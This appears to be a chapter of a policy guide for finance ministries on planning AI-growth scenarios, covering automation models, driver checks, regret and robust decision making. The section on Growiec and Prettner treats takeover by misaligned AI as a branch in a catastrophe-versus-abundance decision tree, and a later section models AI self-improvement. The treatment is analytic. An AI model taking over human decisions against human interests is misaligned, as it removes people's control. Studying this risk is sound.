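Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario assumes that task complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, so more complex tasks are rarer but never disappear. When the complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate. If that rate were 2% a year, the share would be 18% smaller after ten years, but it would never reach zero. Output grows by about 2% a year in this scenario, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

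Korinek and Suh argue that the human brain can perform only so much computation, which suggests that there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people do. If so, machines reach that limit on a definite date. They simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In these simulations, growth becomes up to ten times faster than in the business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation.

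Wages can also fall well before that. A small version of the model shows why. Suppose an economy has one unit of labour and three units of machines, each unit does one unit of work on any task it can perform, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. The table compares the wage in this economy with the wage if it had nine units of machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of machines | Wage with 9 units of machines |
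|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three units of machines, automation first raises wages, because it makes the economy more productive while people remain scarce. By the time machines can do 75% of tasks, there are so many people for the remaining tasks that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Tripling the machines to nine units makes labour scarce again, and the wage rises to 4. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are, even though output is 4 with three units and 10 with nine.

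Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their simulations, AI suddenly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then recover after investment catches up. In the table, this resembles moving from 50% to 75% automation with three units of machines and acquiring the other six only later. A government that saw only the collapse might conclude that human labour had permanently lost its value.

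Planners cannot yet tell which case is true, but a labour ministry could at least investigate which jobs the law would still reserve for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible if society chooses to keep enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, even when machines could do them. Even in the high-growth case, if production needs minerals whose supply is fixed, growth eventually stops and wages still collapse.

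Korinek and Suh assume that machines improve at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy, whereas *GATE* makes progress depend on investment. It combines a model of how computing power and better algorithms improve AI, a model of which tasks AI then automates, and a growth model in which society decides how much to invest. Expanding quickly costs extra, which limits how fast society can build data centres. Economists call such a combination an integrated assessment model, a term they also use for models that link the economy to the climate.

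The choice of model matters most for scenarios about policy or finance. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a tax on data centres would not change when full automation arrives, whereas in *GATE* the tax could delay it. Epoch AI has put *GATE* online so that people can test policies and change its parameters. Comparing runs is more useful than quoting the model's headline growth rate of about 30%, which assumes optimal investment.

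### Catastrophe and abundance in one framework

None of these models allows for the possibility that AI kills everyone, which would also end growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put abundance and catastrophe in one tree with four branch points:

1. Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people?
2. If so, does it take over the most important decisions?
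3. If so, are its goals misaligned, meaning incompatible with human flourishing?
4. If they are aligned at first, does the AI fail to correct them when circumstances change?

Call the probabilities of "yes" p₁ to p₄. Catastrophe follows from a takeover by misaligned AI, or from one by AI that starts out aligned but cannot correct itself:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If AI takes over and stays aligned, the result is abundance, with growth of perhaps 20–30% a year. The remaining branches lead either to ordinary growth without transformative AI or to somewhat faster growth with people still in charge. The table shows all four outcomes for three sets of probabilities that Growiec and Prettner offer only as illustrations.

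| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | People stay in charge | Abundance | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

The three sets give similar chances of catastrophe but describe very different economies. Two people who both put the risk at "about 20%" could therefore disagree completely about what growth the ministry should expect.

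Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. That seems too strong, since a firm's owners can set its goals and leave daily operations to machines, and a parliament doesn't need to meet ten times as often when output is ten times larger. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes extremely fast growth with governments still in control. If that is possible, some of the growth in the abundance column belongs in the column where people stay in charge.

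This also affects their calculations of how much risk is worth taking. They expect faster growth if transformative AI arrives without a takeover, but they compare a takeover only with growth of 1.75% a year, their estimate from historical data. If the alternative were faster growth, people would have less reason to accept the risk of a takeover.

The calculations depend mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3% a year would accept in exchange for 30% growth. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling is worth the same, the planner would accept a 45% chance. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, as most of the estimates they cite suggest, the planner would accept only about 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their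 table has a probability of 0.0028.) Utility has a ceiling on this second assumption, so people already close to it would gain too little from more growth to justify a larger risk of extinction.

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how close people are to the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum a person needs to survive, but their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a dollar figure divided by a minimum of one dollar. If people consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9%. That is about 30 times the published figure, but still far too low to justify rushing ahead for anyone who thinks the real risk is 20%.

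### A fall in AI investment

A ministry that borrows every year also has to plan for shocks that come much sooner. At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in October 2026, the IMF released a scenario in which a decline in AI investment could reduce global GDP by 0.4% by 2028 (Geo News, 2026).

This scenario affects growth through spending. Building data centres and making chips adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful, and GDP loses that contribution when the building stops. The IMF's chief economist said that world trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, and would have grown by closer to 4.6% without AI-related products. These products therefore account for nearly half of the growth in trade. If the building stopped, countries that export chips would suffer much more than the global average.

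A loss of 0.4% is small beside the gains in the substantial and extreme scenarios, but it could come before them. It is a quarter of the 1.6% GDP gain in the modest scenario, although that figure is for the United States and the IMF's is for the world. The damage could be greater if investors panicked. The IMF report warned that weaker AI investment or profits could trigger a market correction, and its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that money leaving AI could threaten financial stability. Economists at Moody's Analytics said a long war in the Middle East could start such a sell-off by raising energy prices and interest rates until AI companies no longer looked profitable.

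The ministry should treat a fall in investment as a shock that could hit any of its four scenarios, because investors can lose confidence in a technology that later transforms the economy. In the slow scenario, the shock would mostly be a temporary loss of output. In the fast ones, it could also delay the boom, since *GATE* links today's investment to tomorrow's computing power and automation. For a government that collects 40% of GDP in tax, a 0.4% fall in GDP would directly reduce revenue by only 0.16% of GDP a year. A two-year delay to a boom it had already borrowed against would cost far more.

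## Checking whether the drivers are known, separable and discrete

The finance ministry's scenarios, like most published ones, depend on five assumptions about the drivers:

1. Planners can name the drivers that matter before they start.
2. Each driver can change while the others stay the same.
3. Each driver comes in distinct levels, so that "slow" and "fast" are different kinds of world and not just two points on a scale.
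4. Data can show which driver produced an outcome.
5. The outcome does not cause the drivers.

The assumptions that the drivers are known, separable and discrete are all inexact for AI and growth. The errors are often harmless, so the planner's job is to find the ones large enough to change the decision.

### Are the drivers known in advance?

The UK's scenarios offer a rare test because the Government Office for Science listed its drivers in 2023 and reviewed the list in 2026. It concluded that the five original drivers still captured the main uncertainties, a fairly good result for a period in which the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending. But after comments from reviewers, it made two substantive changes. Labour displacement became a separate driver instead of a sub-question under adoption, and constraints such as shortages of computing power moved from the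 driver on ownership and access to the one on capability.

The first change matters a lot for growth. On the 2023 list, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would both have looked like worlds of capable, widely used AI, although one is a boom and the other has mass unemployment. The list covered the right topics, but one of its drivers didn't capture the difference that matters most to a finance ministry.

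The office also names factors that it still does not treat as separate drivers. It thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, and that energy and computing power could hold back widespread use in many futures. A later review may well make one of these a separate driver.

In an economic model, an overlooked driver is usually a constant that nobody thought to vary. Korinek and colleagues use the same supply of capital in all three scenarios, but they rerun two of them with other values. The results below are for the start of 2030, relative to an economy without AI.

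| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme | Average wage, substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | −1.6% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +32.4% | +9.7% | +2.1% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | +3.7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | +5.6% |

The supply of capital can therefore determine whether the average worker gains or loses from the same AI. This makes it a critical uncertainty for a ministry that taxes wages, though few people would list it in a workshop on the future of AI.

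### Can each driver vary separately?

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The capability and adoption scores have a correlation of about 0.7 across the five scenarios, but this results from how the office built the scenarios and is not evidence that the two are linked in the real world.

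Drivers can also move together because they share a cause. In Slow Burn, a shortage of computing power holds back capability but not adoption. The same is true in Open Frontier, because firms switch to open-weight models that need less of it. In Augmented Growth, the shortage forces firms to choose where to use AI and protects some jobs. Counting constraints as part of capability captures only one of these effects. A planner who sets capability, adoption and displacement separately could easily make computing power scarce for one purpose and plentiful for another without noticing or explaining it.

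Drivers that move independently can still have effects that depend on one another. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the productivity gain depends on the product of AI's reach (m), its diffusion (d) and the gain on each task (a, in logarithms). Raising d from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.024 to the product when m and a have their modest values, and 0.16 when they have their extreme ones. A ministry that subsidised adoption to achieve this rise would therefore get almost seven times the benefit with the extreme values as with the modest ones.

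### Do the drivers come in distinct levels?

Korinek and colleagues give each of the drivers m, d and a three possible values for 2030, which allows 27 combinations. Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios set all three drivers to their low, middle and high values, respectively. The other 24 combinations mix these levels, and some describe quite different economies.

| Combination | m | d | a | m × d × a |
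|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Limited AI, widely used | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Substantial | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.054 |
| Very capable AI, little used | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Wide reach and use, small gains | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.240 |

If AI is very capable but firms barely use it, the outcome is much closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one. Multiplying by labour's 60% share of costs gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 5%, compared with 3% in the substantial scenario and 14% in the extreme one. A minister told only that AI had become extremely capable could badly overestimate future growth.

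The 27 products also show no natural break between levels. Eleven fall between modest and substantial, and another eleven fall between substantial and extreme. Three combinations tie at 0.054. Only the extreme scenario is clearly separated from the rest, because it requires all three drivers to be at their highest values. Lowering any one of them to its middle value cuts the product by at least a third.

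The combinations are not equally likely. If better AI brings wider use and larger savings, the three published scenarios are a sensible selection. But a mixed case can be worse than any of them, and planning for those three would not prepare a government for it. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation share, lack of new tasks and slow re-employment, and assume that capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the extra GDP, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

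Dividing a continuous driver into bands also discards information. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, compared several ways of predicting events from forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament with over 9,000 participants. The Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another, required continuous measures, such as the number of days left before a question closed, to be sorted into bands. They were less accurate than an adjusted average of the forecasts, which needed no bands, and Martin thinks the lost information probably hurt them. They still beat regression models that did not need bands. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns statistical prediction over at most 18 months or so, but it suggests that banding reduces accuracy and that a method's other strengths can outweigh the loss.

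### Can data tell the drivers apart?

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, m and d always appear multiplied together. An economy where m is 0.2 and d is 0.6 therefore has the same GDP, wages and unemployment as one where m is 0.3 and d is 0.4, because the product is 0.12 in both. No amount of ordinary economic data could show the ministry which economy has more room to grow if adoption speeds up.

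The value of a is also hard to infer. Suppose m is 0.3, d is 0.6 and a is 0.30. The productivity gain is the same as in the substantial scenario, but people do 18% of all work with AI instead of 12%. Labour's share of income would fall further if AI replaced workers equally often in both cases. But if AI replaces workers in half of its uses instead of three quarters, the approximate fall in labour's share is also the same. More widespread AI can therefore produce much the same figures as less widespread AI if it replaces workers in a smaller share of its uses and saves less.

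The ministry therefore needs direct measures, but these give different results. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and those firms had 32% of employees. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks.

The disagreement is largest for a. Trials and studies of leading firms suggest a gain of about 0.30 to 0.45 per task, while an estimate from conversations with Claude gives 1.6, or a fivefold rise in productivity. This gap is much wider than that between the modest and extreme values for 2030. With a at 1.6 and the model's mid-2026 values of m and d (0.14 and 0.10), the product would already be 0.022, nearly twice its modest value for 2030. The higher estimate is probably too high for the whole economy because it leaves out much of the work around each conversation. Still, the example shows that people with the same data can disagree about which scenario they are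 in.

### Does the outcome cause the drivers?

Planners usually set the drivers first and calculate growth from them, but growth also affects the drivers. AI companies spend their revenue on computing power, and they increasingly use AI in their own research. Some feedback could weaken the drivers instead. For example, the protests in Transformation Economy could eventually reduce adoption.

Korinek and colleagues leave these loops out. They describe the gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into *a*, so users have to guess the result of the feedback before they run the model.

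How much this matters depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose an improvement in AI brings in revenue and research help that lead to a second improvement R times as large, then a third R times as large as the second, and so on. If R is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − R) times the first. At R = 0.1, ignoring the feedback understates the total by only a tenth. The total is double the first improvement at R = 0.5 and ten times the first at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, each improvement is larger than the one before.

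*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a number of this type for AI research by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In this model, the switch to self-amplifying progress does not have to happen at a particular level of capability. A general increase in research productivity can speed up progress without bringing the switch closer. When organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. A planner whose only axis is capability could therefore miss the switch.

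### When separate branches are justified

A threshold of this sort is the best reason to treat futures as different in kind. The mathematics is fairly short. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research that improves it:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ).

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^φ. Better software adds research effort, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the exponent φ combines these two effects. If A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is 100% a year, compounded continuously, the growth rate after t years is 1/(1 − φt). When φ is above 0, the rate becomes infinite after 1/φ years.

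| φ | Growth rate after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125% | 250% | – | Infinite after 5 years |
| 0.05 | 105% | 118% | 200% | Infinite after 20 years |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.05 | 95% | 87% | 67% | Slows towards zero |
| −0.2 | 83% | 63% | 33% | Slows towards zero |

For a plan that ends in 2030, the sign of φ matters less than its long-run effect suggests. Values of 0.05 and −0.05 eventually lead to completely different outcomes, but their growth rates hardly differ after one year and differ by only about a third after three. With values of 0.2 and −0.2, growth rates differ fourfold after three years, which would justify separate scenarios. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the equation alone cannot show how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth.

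Economists have tried to infer φ from the past. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* starts from the model dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E rises in line with A, and φ = λ − β. When software improves at a steady rate, its growth rate divided by that of research effort equals λ/β. The conventional conclusion, set out in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is that an explosion should follow automation if software quality has grown faster than research effort.

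But the ratio alone does not determine when the explosion happens. A ratio of 1.25 fits λ = 1 and β = 0.8, which makes φ 0.2 and puts the explosion 5 years away. It also fits λ = 0.25 and β = 0.2, which makes φ 0.05 and puts it 20 years away. A low λ means researchers working in parallel add little, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as future work.

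Automating research may also not be enough to make growth explode across the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a simplified version, output is A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is now productivity across the economy, K is capital and L is labour. If capital grows in line with output, a 1% rise in A eventually raises K by 1/(1 − α)%, or 1.67% when capital's share α is 40%. If machines do all the research, research effort also rises by 1.67%. But according to the historical estimate that Korinek and colleagues use, effort has to rise by 3.1% after each 1% gain in productivity just to keep growth steady. Growth therefore does not explode unless capital's share exceeds about 68%, compared with 55% in the extreme scenario.

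Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in a review of the theory. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field can help research in others and higher output can pay for more research. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A second field can make the difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI does all software research, and each 1% improvement in software adds 1% to research effort but requires 1.2% more effort to keep progress steady. Software progress then slows. Now suppose also that 1% better chips can run 1% more AI researchers,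 that AI does 5% of chip research, and that each 1% improvement in chips requires only 0.2% more effort to keep chip progress steady. The combined loops are then strong enough for growth to explode.

If software improves by 4% while chips improve by 1%, the effort on software rises by 5% and the required effort by 4.8%, so software speeds up. The effort on chips rises by 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, and the required effort by 0.2%, so chips speed up too. If a fixed number of people did all the chip research, both would eventually slow down. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. A branch point based only on whether AI has automated AI research therefore leaves out part of the condition. Nobody has yet settled which side of the threshold the real economy is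 on, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists estimating the condition with economic feedback as an open task.

No real quantity grows to infinity. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an explosive curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow later that decade, and the date is now weeks away. In Burtsev's model, the time needed to develop each new generation of AI limits how fast feedback can work, and increasing difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. Anyone writing an explosive scenario should therefore specify what stops the explosion and how large the economy is by then.

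Separate branches also suit all-or-nothing decisions, such as signing a treaty or passing a liability law. For most other drivers, including diffusion and the saving on each task, the levels are just convenient points on a continuous range.

### The objection that scenario planning relies too much on causes

James Derbyshire and George Wright made a more basic criticism in *Preparing for the Future* (2014), arguing that planners should not depend so heavily on drivers. Scenario planners usually build their stories from chains of cause and effect, so they prepare for futures whose causes they can already imagine. Derbyshire and Wright proposed supplementing scenarios with a method that leaves causes out. It draws on Nassim Taleb's idea of antifragility, which means benefiting from shocks instead of just surviving them. An organisation looks for ways to limit its losses and keep its chances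 of large gains, whatever their cause.

For the finance ministry, this would mean asking what happens if revenue is 10% below plan for three years, without first asking why. An AI crash, mass unemployment or a war could all cause such a shortfall, as could something nobody has thought of. If the ministry could not refinance its debt then, it has found an important weakness without having to identify any drivers.

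Defenders of scenarios can reply that drivers and levels are only aids to thought. The Government Office for Science doesn't think that adoption must end up at exactly 3 out of 5, and it says that the real future will include elements of every scenario. This is a good defence of scenarios in a workshop meant to make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore, but it is weaker when a ministry budgets using a scenario's growth rate, because the choice of levels then affects how much the ministry borrows.

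Ignoring causes also has a drawback, because shortfalls of the same size can need different responses. The ministry can borrow its way through a temporary fall in revenue after an AI crash, but if revenue falls because income has moved permanently from wages to capital, it needs to change what it taxes. It makes sense to use the cause-free test to find out what the ministry could not withstand, and drivers to work out how it should respond.

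### Practical checks and remedies

The planner can look for missing drivers by varying every constant in the model across its plausible range, one at a time. If varying a constant changes the decision, that constant should become a driver. The planner should also ask someone who did not help make the list of drivers to explain a bad outcome using only factors missing from it.

For drivers that may not be separable, the planner can ask experts to estimate a range for one driver at each level of another. They might estimate that diffusion in 2030 would be 10–40% if capability is low and 20–70% if it is high. Those ranges overlap a lot, so the planner should include at least one scenario with high capability and low diffusion. If they barely overlapped, the planner could treat capability and diffusion as a single driver. Each scenario should also state the supply of shared inputs, such as computing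 power, and what that supply limits.

Planners can deal with arbitrary levels by starting from the decision. Suppose the ministry's tax cut pays for itself only if AI raises productivity by at least 5%. By the approximation above, m × d × a must then be at least 0.083. Eight of the 27 combinations reach that figure, all with d at 0.4 or 0.6. With d at 0.2, even the highest values of m and a give only 0.080. Within these ranges, the tax cut therefore needs diffusion above 20%, however capable AI becomes. This is more useful to the ministry than knowing that the policy works in the extreme scenario and fails in the other two. A computer can run the same test on continuous ranges, so the answer doesn't depend on the planner's choice of levels.

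To test whether data could distinguish two scenarios, the planner can write down the figures each would produce in 2028, remove the labels, and ask a colleague to identify them. If the colleague can't, the ministry should pay for a direct measure, such as a survey of how many tasks in each occupation people actually do with AI, or choose a policy that works in both scenarios.

Feedback is the hardest problem to fix, but building each scenario a year at a time is a simple remedy. The planner works out growth, AI revenue and unemployment for 2027, then uses those results to set investment, adoption and public resistance for 2028. It helps to replace fixed levels with rules, such as "AI companies spend half of each year's extra revenue on computing power". The ministry can then change half to a quarter and see whether the boom still happens.

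## Testing policies across many futures

The simplest way to test a policy is to work out what would happen if it were adopted in each scenario, then record whether it meets its goal and, if it doesn't, why.

### The test on paper

Suppose the finance ministry is considering a £5 billion programme to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The ministry wants most of them to find new work within a year. The record for its four scenarios might look like this.

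| Scenario | Does the programme work? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, little adoption | Hardly matters | Few office workers lose their jobs |
| Fast progress, wide adoption, stable jobs | Yes | Employers are hiring for new roles |
| Fast progress, wide adoption, mass unemployment | No | There are too few vacancies, whatever skills people have |
| Fast progress, resistance keeps AI out | Not at first | Few people need it until the resistance fades, and then many do at once |

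The reasons a policy succeeds or fails in a test are more useful than the result itself. When the problem is a shortage of vacancies, spending more on courses won't help, but supporting demand might. If resistance could fade suddenly, the ministry should set up a small programme that it can expand quickly.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that many AI policies fail this sort of test. One example is retraining, because an AI that can do all knowledge work may soon be able to do the jobs people are retraining for. The post advises planners to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the scenario is following their own interests. If two rival countries sign a safety agreement, for example, the writer has to explain why neither looks for a way out. The group caught one of its own mistakes this way. After writing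 a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that much of the technology for checking compliance does not exist yet, so it added a crash programme to develop it.

How useful a policy looks can depend heavily on the scenario used to test it. The AI Futures Project tests a law making AI developers liable for harm in the *AI 2027* scenario, and finds that it does little when OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. But in the finance ministry's tree of possible events, a court ruling on liability determines whether firms use AI agents for important work. The AI Futures Project accepts that a policy can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem, and warns that people tend to overestimate how likely a future is once they have written it out in detail.

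If a policy's success depends on how other people react, a role-play may be a better test. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants face a national crisis on the way to a world transformed by AI. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them through it.

### How the UK recommends using its scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, a team works backwards from the future the UK wants. In stress testing, the team puts its policy into all five scenarios and asks what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what to start, stop or change now. In the third exercise, the team adds a shock: an existing policy fails, a trend stops or something unexpected happens, such as worldwide support for AI safety standards. Favourable shocks are worth testing too, because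 a plan designed for a divided world might waste money in a cooperative one.

The office leaves UK policy out of the scenarios so that departments can add their own. If the Transformation Economy scenario already included a large retraining programme, a department could not use it to see what happens without one.

A policy large enough to matter will also change the scenario. A tax on automation, for instance, might slow adoption and prevent some of the unemployment the department had assumed. The department should work out these effects before judging the policy. The office encourages this by asking teams whether their proposals make particular scenarios more likely.

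England's health department adapted three of the scenarios, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what risks they posed. The published case study describes how the department built its test but not which policies failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the exercise changed anything.

### Comparing policies by regret

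Sometimes every policy fails in at least one scenario, and the ministry still has to choose one. It can compare them by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same scenario. The invented figures below show each policy's effect on the public finances, in billions of pounds, relative to the ministry's current forecast, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow growth | Boom | Slump | Worst regret |
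|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut taxes now | −10 (10) | +10 (0) | −30 (28) | 28 |
| Cut taxes once a boom is visible | 0 (0) | +7 (3) | −15 (13) | 13 |
| Build up a reserve | −3 (3) | +2 (8) | −2 (0) | 8 |

In the slump, for example, the reserve gives the best result, −2. Cutting taxes now gives −30, so its regret is 28.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest worst regret, which here is the reserve. But if the ministry removes the slump from the table, the worst regrets become 10 for cutting taxes now, 3 for waiting and 8 for the reserve, so waiting becomes the choice under this rule.

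Suppose the ministry keeps the slump and adds a fourth scenario, runaway growth, in which the three policies gain £70 billion, £35 billion and £25 billion. Their regrets in that scenario are 0, £35 billion and £45 billion. That makes cutting taxes now the policy with the smallest worst regret, £28 billion. Each of the three policies has the smallest worst regret under one of these sets of scenarios, so an official who wanted a tax cut could make it come out best by adding an extreme boom.

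A more cautious rule is to choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. This rule also favours the reserve in the original three scenarios, and still does when runaway growth is added. But it leaves out the £45 billion that the ministry would give up in that scenario. Under either rule, one extreme scenario can determine which policy is chosen, which is a good reason to test policies against many more than three or four scenarios.

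### Robust decision making

Robust decision making grew out of a dispute about computer models at RAND. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

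Robert Lempert and his colleagues later developed an answer: a model that cannot predict a war may still reveal the conditions in which a plan would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as improving decisions instead of predictions. The method has four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the available policies, the uncertain inputs and a model that connects them. They give each input a range instead of a single value.
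2. A computer runs each policy through thousands of combinations of inputs.
3. Analysts look for what the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those failures, then test it again.

When analysts test a tax cut across many futures, a minister who expects an AI boom and one who doesn't can still agree on when it would fail. In conventional analysis, they would have to agree on probabilities before anyone could calculate the best policy. Analysts often compare policies by counting the futures in which each has low regret, so a single extreme case among 10,000 barely affects the comparison.

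The ministry's tax cut pays for itself only if productivity rises by at least 5%, which requires m × d × a to be at least 0.083. Suppose m (AI's reach) could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, d (diffusion) from 0.2 to 0.6, and a (the gain on each task) from 0.3 to 0.8. In 10,000 runs spread evenly over these ranges, the tax cut fails to pay for itself about 6,360 times.

### Scenario discovery

The ministry then needs to know what those failures have in common. In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches for a simple region of inputs that contains most of the failures. That region becomes the scenario. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

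A common algorithm for this, the patient rule induction method, starts with all the runs. It removes a thin slice from the top or bottom of one input's range, choosing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. Then it repeats this, producing a series of smaller and smaller regions. Analysts choose between the regions using two measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that are inside the region.
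- **Density** is the share of runs inside the region that are failures.

The table compares three regions for the tax cut, with round numbers for their boundaries.

| Region | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d below 0.4 | 5,000 | 4,240 | 67% | 85% |
| d below 0.3 | 2,500 | 2,380 | 37% | 95% |
| d below 0.4 and m below 0.4 | 3,330 | 3,130 | 49% | 94% |

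Lowering the limit on d from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the density but misses many more failures. Keeping it at 0.4 and adding a limit on m gives nearly the same density with much better coverage. The ministry could describe this region as a world where AI affects less than 40% of work and firms use it for less than 40% of that work.

The search puts the boundary between low and high diffusion at 0.4, near the point where this policy starts to fail, so nobody has to choose that boundary beforehand. Another policy would have a different boundary. A smaller tax cut that needed only a 2% rise in productivity would fail in far fewer runs.

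The ranges are still a choice, though. If d could be as low as 0 instead of 0.2, the share of runs that fail would rise from 64% to 76%. For the region with d below 0.4, coverage would rise from 67% to 81% and density from 85% to 92%, even though the tax cut was the same. A density of 85% therefore means an 85% chance of failure only if the evenly spread runs happen to match the real odds.

The regions are also only approximations, because they have straight sides and the true boundary is a curved surface on which m × d × a equals 0.083. The ministry can read this boundary from the formula, so it doesn't need an algorithm here. The search is more useful for a simulation with dozens of inputs, where nobody knows the boundary in advance.

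The last step is to revise the policy. Suppose the ministry waits until d reaches 0.4 before it cuts taxes. It then makes the cut in 5,000 runs and fails in 2,120 of them, a third of the original number of failures. But it misses about 760 runs in which the cut would have paid for itself. A second search would show that 59% of the remaining failures have m below 0.3. If the ministry also waits for m to reach 0.3, failures fall to about 880, but missed successes rise to about 1,190. The ministry has to judge whether that is a good trade, based on how much worse it thinks a failed tax cut is than a missed opportunity.

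### An application to the Colorado River

One of the most extensive applications of robust decision making was to the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010, seven US states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began to study whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They drew on historical flows, evidence about flows in the distant past, and climate projections. They combined these with six paths for water demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 futures. According to Lempert (2016), the analysis used the client's existing simulation model and covered 26 measures of performance, including water supply, energy and recreation.

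Scenario discovery showed that supplies to the southern part of the basin were vulnerable under two conditions: a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Similar conditions already appeared in the historical record, so the threat did not depend on any climate projection being right.

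The study then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One package focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third contained every measure from either, and the last only the measures common to both. In the simulation, a manager checked the levels of the main reservoirs and recent river flows every year. If they fell below set limits, the manager started the next project on the list, so investment was higher in dry futures than in wet ones. The common measures were natural candidates for early action, because people could support them whether they cared more about reliable supply or the environment.

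### Why there are few applications to AI

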